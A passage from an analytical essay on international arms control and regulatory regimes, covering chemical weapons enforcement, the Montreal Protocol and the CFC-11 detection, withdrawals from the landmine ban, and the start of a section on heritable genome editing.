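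On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation of a September 2024 tear-gas attack. Quell (2026), in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, reports that the investigation is the first to tie such a weapon to the Russian military, partly through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that appears to show a drone dropping the grenade. The OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, a statement that does not endorse the conclusion. Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*.

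Ukraine is not an impartial judge of Russia's conduct, but Russia has not offered a convincing alternative explanation for so many grenades. Thirty-four countries and the EU want the OPCW itself to identify the perpetrators (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). The alleged attacks have continued despite this pressure and Russia's loss of standing in the organisation. On 24 November, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111 (UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*).

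### Aum Shinrikyo

A group that is not a state can ignore treaties. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of followers, including trained chemists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It bought chemicals and equipment through its own companies and built a plant to make sarin. In June 1994 members released the gas in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen and injuring thousands.

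The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and its routine inspections would probably have missed the plant anyway, because inspectors visit declared sites. The Japanese police had the best chance of preventing the second attack. They had found traces of sarin by-products near the sect's compound months earlier but did not raid it in time. The Convention helps less directly, by obliging every party to make chemical weapons a crime for its citizens and to control trade in the main ingredients. Japan passed a law against sarin a month after the subway attack and ratified the Convention that September.

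Aum also tried repeatedly to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, but as far as investigators know, nobody fell ill. The group's money and scientific training were evidently not enough. Cheaper DNA would have helped it little, because it failed at the practical side of the work. But one group's failure thirty years ago is weak evidence of what better-trained people could do today, and Aum's sarin killed people even though it was impure and crudely spread.

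### What inspection added

Moscow's record offers a rough comparison of the two conventions. The biological convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme under it. Under the chemical convention, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of weapons and destroyed them under international inspection.

Inspection only partly explains Russia's cuts to its chemical arsenal. The Soviet leaders of 1971 were building up an arsenal during the Cold War, whereas Russia in the 1990s was poor, wanted good relations with the West and received foreign money to build its destruction plants. The poisonings also suggest that Russia kept a small secret chemical capability throughout. Still, inspection made the cuts believable. The United States would hardly have destroyed its own stockpile on a Russian promise alone, given what it had just learned about the biological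 programme.

Inspectors also established reliable facts about violations sooner. Outsiders waited thirteen years to investigate the deaths in Sverdlovsk, while in Ukraine the OPCW reported on the first samples about two months after the attack. In the earlier model, faster discovery makes cheating less attractive if discovery leads to a penalty. Syria kept attacking after inspectors exposed it, because Russia shielded it from the Security Council. The lack of a penalty in these cases was a political choice that better inspection could not have changed.

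American history only partly supports the view that inspectors had an easy job because armies no longer wanted gas. Gas does have military drawbacks, since modern soldiers have masks and protective suits, the wind can blow it back on its users, and explosives usually work better. Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, but they consider it too simple to say that a useful weapon can never be banned. Congress ordered the destruction of the old American stockpile in 1985, years before the Convention, but the same law was part of a bargain that let the army replace it. The United States began producing a new type of nerve-gas shell in 1987, which suggests it still thought such weapons useful, and it gave up the right to retaliate with gas only as the treaty neared completion.

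Gas is also far more useful against people without protection. Iraqi commanders relied on it to break up Iranian attacks, and Assad's forces used it to drive fighters and civilians out of towns they could not easily take. Western intelligence agencies believe that Russian troops use tear gas to force Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open. Low military value therefore helps explain why the United States and Russia could safely destroy their stockpiles, but it does not explain why nearly every weaker state also renounced a weapon that might have helped it against a poorly equipped neighbour or its own rebels.

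## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty limiting chemicals that destroy ozone, first tightened it eighteen months after it took effect. Its drafters had expected the science and the available substitutes to change, and they included a procedure for updating it. By contrast, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of controlled chemicals 22 years after it took effect.

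Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs ultraviolet radiation high in the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers used from the 1930s in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and, later, insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

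In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) recounts. Scientists still disputed the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The protocol's modest first limits required richer countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze their use of three halons, which are gases used to put out fires.

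### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

The limits apply to each country's production and consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so governments can calculate it from factory and customs records without tracking individual refrigerators. Governments weight each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11.

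Article 2 lets the parties change the limits on listed chemicals through a decision called an adjustment. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. A party can then propose new limits or dates, and the treaty's secretariat must send the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus at the meeting. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change.

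In the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users great power. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this test with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. According to the article quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it normally enters into force six months after the parties receive formal notice. The parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it.

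The parties can tighten limits on chemicals already covered through an adjustment, which binds all of them, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. They used both methods in London in 1990. The adjustments were adopted on 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). They replaced the 50 per cent cut in the original CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. The amendment, which added more CFCs and two solvents, did not have enough ratifications to enter into force until August 1992. That November, the parties made another adjustment that brought forward the CFC phase-out in richer countries to 1996, which was also binding on all parties (*Montreal Protocol Handbook*).

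An adjustment can change as little as one number. The cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early substitute for CFCs, was originally a country's HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 3.1 per cent of its CFC consumption that year. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight". For a country that consumed 2,000 weighted tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 of CFCs in 1989, the cap would have fallen from 5,100 tonnes to 4,800 without its parliament having to ratify the change.

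Three panels provide the evidence for such decisions. One assesses the ozone layer, another assesses how its loss affects health and the environment, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), judges which substitutes work and what they cost. For its report on the needs of developing countries, TEAP (2026) drew on foam and chemicals specialists from countries including Argentina, Australia and the United States. Some of the panel's experts have worked for companies with a stake in the outcome. But those companies know whether a new foam insulates properly, and without the panel, governments would have to rely on what the companies told them in private.

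### Why outsiders joined

If only some countries had limited CFCs, factories could have moved to the others. The Protocol therefore required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and the London Amendment banned exports to them starting in 1993. Parties later extended the import ban to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Non-parties that showed they obeyed the limits were exempt from these bans. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992, probably in part because the bans threatened its trade. In the earlier model, the bans lowered the temptation payoff (T) for states that would otherwise have profited from staying out.

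Developing countries had contributed little to the damage and wanted affordable refrigerators. The Protocol gave those with low consumption per person ten extra years to meet each of the original limits. China and India still did not join, and asked who would pay for the switch. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the additional cost of replacing equipment and chemicals. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing and richer countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so donors cannot decide alone how to spend the money.

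The parties can also exempt a use from a phase-out if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and no feasible alternative exists. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers propelled by CFCs. Companies needed years to develop and test replacements, and the parties regularly reviewed requests for exemptions until the last exemptions ended in the 2010s. Without this provision, governments would have had to choose between breaking the treaty and depriving patients of medicine.

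### From CFCs to HFCs

Insulating foam shows how one substitute led to another. Manufacturers used CFC-11 to form the bubbles in the foam until the phase-out, when many switched to HCFC-141b, which does about a tenth as much damage to ozone per tonne. As limits on HCFCs approached, some moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) such as HFC-245fa, which contain no chlorine and so do not deplete ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Foam makers can now use hydrocarbons, which are cheap but flammable, or newer fluorinated gases that break down within days or weeks.

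| Chemicals | Effect | Limits in richer countries | Limits in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Destroy ozone and warm the climate | Ended by 1996 | Ended by 2010 |
| HCFCs | Destroy less ozone and warm the climate | Ended by 2020, except for small amounts to service old equipment | End in 2030, with a similar exception |
| HFCs | Warm the climate | Cut by 85 per cent by 2036 | Cut by 80 per cent by 2045 in most countries, and by 85 per cent by 2047 in the rest |

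The parties brought forward the HCFC phase-out dates by adjustment in 2007. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, so controlling them required an amendment, which the parties adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. By September 2026, 174 of the Protocol's 198 parties had joined the Kigali Amendment, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). Iran has not joined, and the head of its ozone unit blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks, Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports. From 2033, parties to the amendment must stop trading HFCs with states outside it.

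The limits changed what chemical companies wanted. DuPont, an American firm that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980. Substitutes would cost more than CFCs, and few customers would pay extra while CFCs remained legal. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and it began to support international limits. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. A phase-out would end a business that provided only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue and create demand for new products that smaller rivals would find hard to make.

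Some users also saved money. Aerosol makers found that hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs, and electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or avoid cleaning them. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* (2026), an opinion article, argues that binding schedules gave industry the confidence to invest. The article favours extending the Protocol's approach to other pollutants, but DuPont's conduct supports its claim about investment. Most of the substitutes were not on sale in 1987, so the treaty helped create the technology that later made compliance easy.

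The same effect appeared in American politics. The US Senate, which had rejected the nuclear test ban, approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. American manufacturers had lobbied for it, partly because they already sold replacements for HFCs.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that somebody appeared to be making CFC-11 again. The Protocol had banned its production for almost every use worldwide since 2010. The amount in the atmosphere was still falling, but since 2012 it had fallen only about half as fast as before.

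Sunlight destroys a roughly constant fraction of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, which allows scientists to estimate how much is entering it:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

In the mid-2010s the atmosphere held about 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11. Each year sunlight destroyed about one part in 57, or 93,000 tonnes, but the total fell by only about 23,000 tonnes, so new emissions must have been around 70,000 tonnes. Much of this leaked from old refrigerators and foam, but leaks from an ageing stock should not have increased. Using more exact figures, Montzka's team found that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent.

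Changes in high-altitude winds could also have slowed the decline. But concentrations had risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, and the gas takes about a year to travel from north to south. This pointed to a new source in the north, and measurements of other gases in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

Scientists then used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions. They ran weather models backwards from each spike to estimate where the air had picked up the gas. In 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. It was cheaper than its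 substitute, HCFC-141b, whose supply China was restricting to meet its next deadline. The move from one substitute to another had thus given small factories a reason to return to CFC-11.

China raided factories, destroyed illegal plants and increased its own monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. *Earth's ozone layer recovery back on track* (Axios, 2023) reported that the decline had put recovery back on course. The timing of the decline strongly suggests that exposure and enforcement caused it, since no cheaper substitute appeared that year.

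The source of the rest is less clear. NOAA says that observations identified the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions, but that gaps in monitoring and uncertainty about leaks from old products make it impossible to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped. Few stations measure these gases near other industrial regions, so a similar factory elsewhere might have gone unnoticed.

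Atmospheric monitoring detected this violation without factory inspections, though it took about six years. The factories served no state purpose, unlike the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting them. If a government had needed CFC-11 for its security, it would probably have responded to the same measurements with years of denials.

### Recovery and compliance in 2026

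The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since about 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA and NOAA scientists now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

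The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but NASA ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica that year created the conditions for heavy ozone loss. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

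Formal compliance is also good. The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). When a country misses a target, a committee of ten parties usually negotiates a plan for it to catch up. The committee did this in the 1990s, when Russia admitted it could not end CFC production on time. Other countries restricted trade in Russian CFCs and paid to close the plants, and production stopped in 2000. At their November 2025 meeting, the parties adopted all nine decisions the committee proposed, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports.

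The Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, and this exemption now causes more trouble than missed targets. The parties assumed that only 0.5 per cent of feedstocks would escape. But Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from their study that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. These figures imply emissions about nineteen times what feedstock use in 2000 would have produced at the assumed rate.

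The study estimates that at current rates this will delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to 2073. That is much later than the 2022 assessment's date of 2040, apparently because 2073 is when ozone-destroying chemicals will return to their 1980 level. Ozone itself should recover sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Delegates discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

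Countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making an HCFC, also differ from what scientists infer from air measurements, according to KT Press. The 2025 meeting agreed to improve regional monitoring, but Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. If monitoring stations close, the next illegal factory could take longer to detect than the last one did.

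Future funding is also uncertain. The Multilateral Fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the following three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on the amount in Kigali in November, and VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports it as $695 million, which would be a 28 per cent cut. This may be an error, because it rearranges the digits of the previous total. If it is correct, some countries may struggle to replace HFCs on schedule.

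### An easier line than most

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in 1987, so governments had few producers to regulate and could give each of them time to switch to substitutes. Countries also had little to gain from breaking the limits, because keeping CFCs made refrigerators and foam somewhat cheaper but did not give a country the power to threaten its neighbours.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Protocol's benefits to the United States, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would exceed the costs more than a hundredfold. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the estimated benefits to the United States would have been over fifty times its costs. These estimates covered more than a century and put a high value on each life saved, but even far smaller benefits would have exceeded the costs. The United States therefore stood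 to gain from cutting CFCs whatever others did, whereas a state that gives up missiles while others keep them may endanger itself.

The Protocol's procedures seem to achieve less without these advantages. Nitrous oxide also destroys ozone, but the parties have not added it to the Protocol's lists. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) lists the gas's continued increase among the concerns for this century. Most human emissions of it come from farming, chiefly from fertiliser and manure, so a limit would affect hundreds of millions of farmers who have no simple substitute.

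## The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

Every country that made CFCs eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Campaigners for a landmine ban in the 1990s expected some of the largest military powers to refuse to join, and went ahead without them.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or civilian, steps on it or catches a tripwire, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and later kill people as mines do. Neither weapon has changed greatly since governments banned it, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several of Russia's neighbours decided they might need such weapons after all.

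### Negotiating without a veto

Governments first tried to limit both weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Talks under the treaty in the mid-1990s produced only modest rules on mines because the heaviest users could block anything stronger. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that he closed the conference by inviting governments to return in fourteen months and sign a complete ban.

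Canada and other small and middle-sized powers worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of private groups that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea. Because the talks did not require consensus, the other governments could refuse without giving up the treaty. They did, and the United States stayed out. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention, which took effect on 1 March 1999.

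Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they may not use reservations to exempt themselves from particular articles. The treaty still allows anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing the target.

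Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions from 2007, known as the Oslo Process. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) write in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that, unlike in the consensus talks, states committed to a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups alongside governments. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. Its definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each can find a single target and disable itself if it fails, so European armies could keep some advanced anti-tank shells.

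Because no state had a veto, both treaties were stricter and quicker to negotiate, but states that would have blocked them could decline to sign. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty.

### Members, stockpiles and victims

Neither treaty has an inspectorate. Parties report on their own stocks and minefields, and campaign researchers at the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor compare those reports with field evidence, press coverage and social media. ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) calls the project the de facto monitoring regime for both treaties. Its researchers have no right to enter a military depot, and they work for organisations that want the bans to succeed. They have still published detailed evidence against Ukraine, a party many of their supporters sympathise with.

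| | Ottawa Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112, plus 12 states that have signed but not ratified |
| Stocks destroyed | Over 55 million mines, by 94 states | 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets, by 42 states |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, from mines and other explosive remnants of war | 1,063, from attacks and unexploded bomblets |
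| Withdrawals | Five | One |

The cluster munition figures come from Human Rights Watch (2026) and Mines Action Canada. Every party to the cluster munition treaty has destroyed its declared stocks, and Peru finished last, in December 2023, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025). Compliance with the mine ban has been less complete. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists Greece and Ukraine as still holding mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively.

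Landmine casualties in 2025 were 10 per cent higher than in 2024 and the highest since 2020. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of them were civilians. The total is a poor measure of how well the treaty's members comply with it, because just over half the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), which never joined. Syria's figure rose largely because refugees returned to already contaminated land.

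Homemade mines, mostly laid by rebels and militias, cause more casualties than factory-made ones (2,077 compared with 1,540 in 2024, according to ICBL-CMC). But the casualties from factory-made mines are more worrying for the treaty, because they tripled between 2020 and 2024.

### Effects on states that never joined

Supporters of the two bans have long argued that they would make the weapons shameful even for countries that did not join. There was fair evidence for this in the late 2010s. CSIS found that 41 of more than 50 landmine producers and 18 of 34 cluster munition producers had stopped. Many of them had joined the treaties, but Argentina had not joined the cluster munition ban when it stopped production. The United States had not joined that ban either when Textron, its last manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would end production. In 2014 the United States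 also restricted its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula.

Use was rare too. CSIS found only two governments that had recently used anti-personnel mines, Myanmar's and North Korea's. UN News (2025) reports that ten countries had used cluster munitions in the fifteen years since the treaty banning them took effect, and that none of the ten was a party to it.

The treaties don't fully explain this restraint. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the Ottawa Convention, so the treaty was partly the result of a change in opinion that had already influenced US policy. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) offers another sign of stigma in the protests by Israel and Cambodia, neither of which has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them. This is weak evidence, because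 a country under attack has every reason to protest, whatever it thinks of the weapon.

American restraint was also easy to reverse. In late 2024 the Biden administration twice announced transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, contradicting its own 2022 policy. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration undid earlier limits on use. It also reports that American aircraft may have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, though the evidence is of anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not ban. Russia, Iran, Myanmar and North Korea have all recently used anti-personnel mines.

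States outside the bans seem to have held back mainly while they had little use for the weapons. Russia, for example, laid mines on an enormous scale once it was fighting a large land war.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty, both of which require six months' notice. It gave notice under the cluster munitions convention in September 2024 and left in March 2025. The next withdrawals were from the mine ban. According to ICBL-CMC, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February.

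The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawing from the mine ban on 18 March 2025. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Belarus is a party to the ban, so their argument about an enemy free to use mines applied only to Russia. Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changing situation.

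Some of these countries' commanders had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. Latvia's armed forces reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against withdrawal. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that guarding minefields around the clock in peacetime would take many soldiers. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in June 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, that they did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability.

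The ministers issued their joint statement only three months after the Estonian assessment. Russia's army had not changed much in that time, but Donald Trump had returned to office and European governments had become less sure of American protection. The ministers did not give this as a reason, though it probably influenced them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the International Committee of the Red Cross and at least 22 parties expressed deep concern, but ICBL-CMC calls the wider reaction relatively muted. The five states faced no penalty because the treaty gave them the right to withdraw.

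No sixth party is known to have given notice of withdrawal by early December 2026, and six exits from two treaties are too few to show whether one withdrawal leads to others. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined the mine ban in the same period, Lebanon during a conflict.

### Ukraine's claim to suspend the ban

Under an unusual condition in the Ottawa Convention, a state that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out remains bound by the treaty until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not lawfully leave while it was at war with Russia. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it would instead "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war.

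According to Global Rift, Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine might also appeal to general treaty law, which sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. But the mine ban's negotiators evidently foresaw war, because they wrote a withdrawal rule for it and banned mines "under any circumstances". Ukraine also cannot treat Russian mine-laying as a breach that releases Ukraine from the treaty, because Russia never joined it.

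Several states filed objections with the UN, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026) reports that the treaty's 22nd meeting of parties, in December 2025, concluded that the treaty does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound. TASS is a Russian state agency with an interest in embarrassing Ukraine, but an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), also says that the treaty does not allow the suspension. The objectors have a much stronger legal case but no means of enforcing it.

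The wartime condition was meant to keep states in the treaty when they would be most tempted to leave, but it also gave any state that expected an invasion a reason to leave before the invasion began. Finland's explanation is consistent with this, since a government that waited for an immediate threat might have been too late to withdraw.

### Has production resumed?

According to TASS's summary of the ICBL's latest annual report, a Ukrainian organisation called DrukArmy has mass-produced 3D-printed mines since at least June 2025, apparently on orders from the military. Ukrainian forces have dropped some mines from drones. Ukraine has long denied making anti-personnel mines. Small producers can now print a simple mine, but the weapon works much as it did in 1997.

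Poland is preparing to produce mines on a much larger scale. It intends to acquire almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, up from the one million reported in March 2025. That is more than a quarter of the number that the treaty's members have destroyed since the 1990s. According to Common Dreams, the ICBL expects that Polish production could begin "as early as the end of 2026", and there was no public confirmation by early December that it had started. According to Kyiv Post, Poland says it could mine its border with Russia within 48 hours.

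Finland plans to start producing one million mines in 2028. Lithuania has opened talks with Poland and Ukraine about production, and Latvia hopes to buy mines with EU money, according to the Polish defence website Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026). None of the five states that left the treaty is known to have laid mines since leaving. Ukraine uses them even though it is still bound by the treaty.

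### Correction or failure?

Defenders of the withdrawals can argue that frontline states corrected a one-sided rule. In terms of the earlier model, mutual restraint was never possible, because Russia kept its mines whatever its neighbours did. Giving up mines was a small sacrifice for those neighbours while war seemed remote, and Finland and Poland joined the ban only in 2012. The sacrifice became larger when Russia invaded Ukraine.

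The military argument also has some merit. Soldiers can lift legal anti-tank mines by hand, and anti-personnel mines laid among them make that slower and more dangerous. Deep Russian minefields containing both kinds helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International replies, in Portal Obronny, that nobody produced data during Poland's withdrawal process showing that anti-personnel mines had stopped Russian troops. Experts cited in Portal Obronny credit the whole system of barriers. The effect of each part is hard to isolate, but the earlier advice of the Latvian, Estonian and Finnish forces suggests that anti-personnel mines are useful rather than essential.

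Critics say the withdrawals show that a humanitarian rule failed when it was first needed. A promise never to lay mines matters mainly in war, and it does little to protect civilians if governments keep it only while they expect peace. Ukraine now has about 132,000 square kilometres of land that may contain mines or other explosives, more than a fifth of the country. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, has rejected the idea that an army can make mines "safe".

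But parties to the landmine ban had fought wars before this. Governments in Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and several other member states have fought armed groups that lay mines, and ICBL-CMC lists only the armed groups as recent users there. The governments kept to the ban even though the armed groups had not agreed to it. The cluster munition ban has an even better record, with no confirmed use by any party since states adopted it in 2008. However, the governments fighting these armed groups did not face a stronger army that might overrun the country.

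Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in both treaties. Its border with Russia is less than 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is about 1,340 kilometres, so Norway had less ground to defend and less to gain from leaving.

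## The restriction on heritable genome editing

Finland and Poland left the mine ban because they feared Russia, but no government has a comparable reason to want gene-edited children. The people who have wanted heritable editing are individual scientists, company founders and couples who carry inherited diseases. No worldwide treaty covers the subject, so the main restraints on them are national law, control of research money and the opinion of other scientists.

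Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell that is then used to produce a child. The child's descendants can inherit the change because it also reaches the cells that produce the child's eggs or sperm. Doctors already treat patients by editing other cells, such as blood or liver cells, but the patients' children do not inherit those changes.

Older editing tools required scientists to engineer a new protein for each stretch of DNA they wanted to change. In 2012, researchers adapted CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a tool that finds its target with a short guide molecule, which laboratories can order cheaply. Fertility clinics already knew how to handle embryos. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's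 *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Gene therapies for patients routinely cost millions. Unlike a nuclear weapons programme, embryo editing needs no rare material that governments could count or withhold.

### Law, money and reputation

The only binding international rule against heritable genome editing is in the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which opened for signature in 1997. The Convention forbids any intervention meant to change the genome of a person's descendants. *Comparative analysis of regulations and studies on stem cell therapies* notes that Switzerland and some EU countries have adopted it. About thirty states are parties, but Britain and Germany are not and rely on their own laws. Each party sets its own penalties for violations.

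Surveys of national rules give different counts of bans, depending on which countries they cover and what they treat as a ban. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reported in 2014 that, of 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells, 13 prohibited heritable genome editing. A survey of 39 countries, cited in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, found that 25 banned it in legislation and four (China, India, Ireland and Japan) in guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce than legislation. Nine more had ambiguous rules, and one, evidently the United States, restricted heritable editing without banning it.

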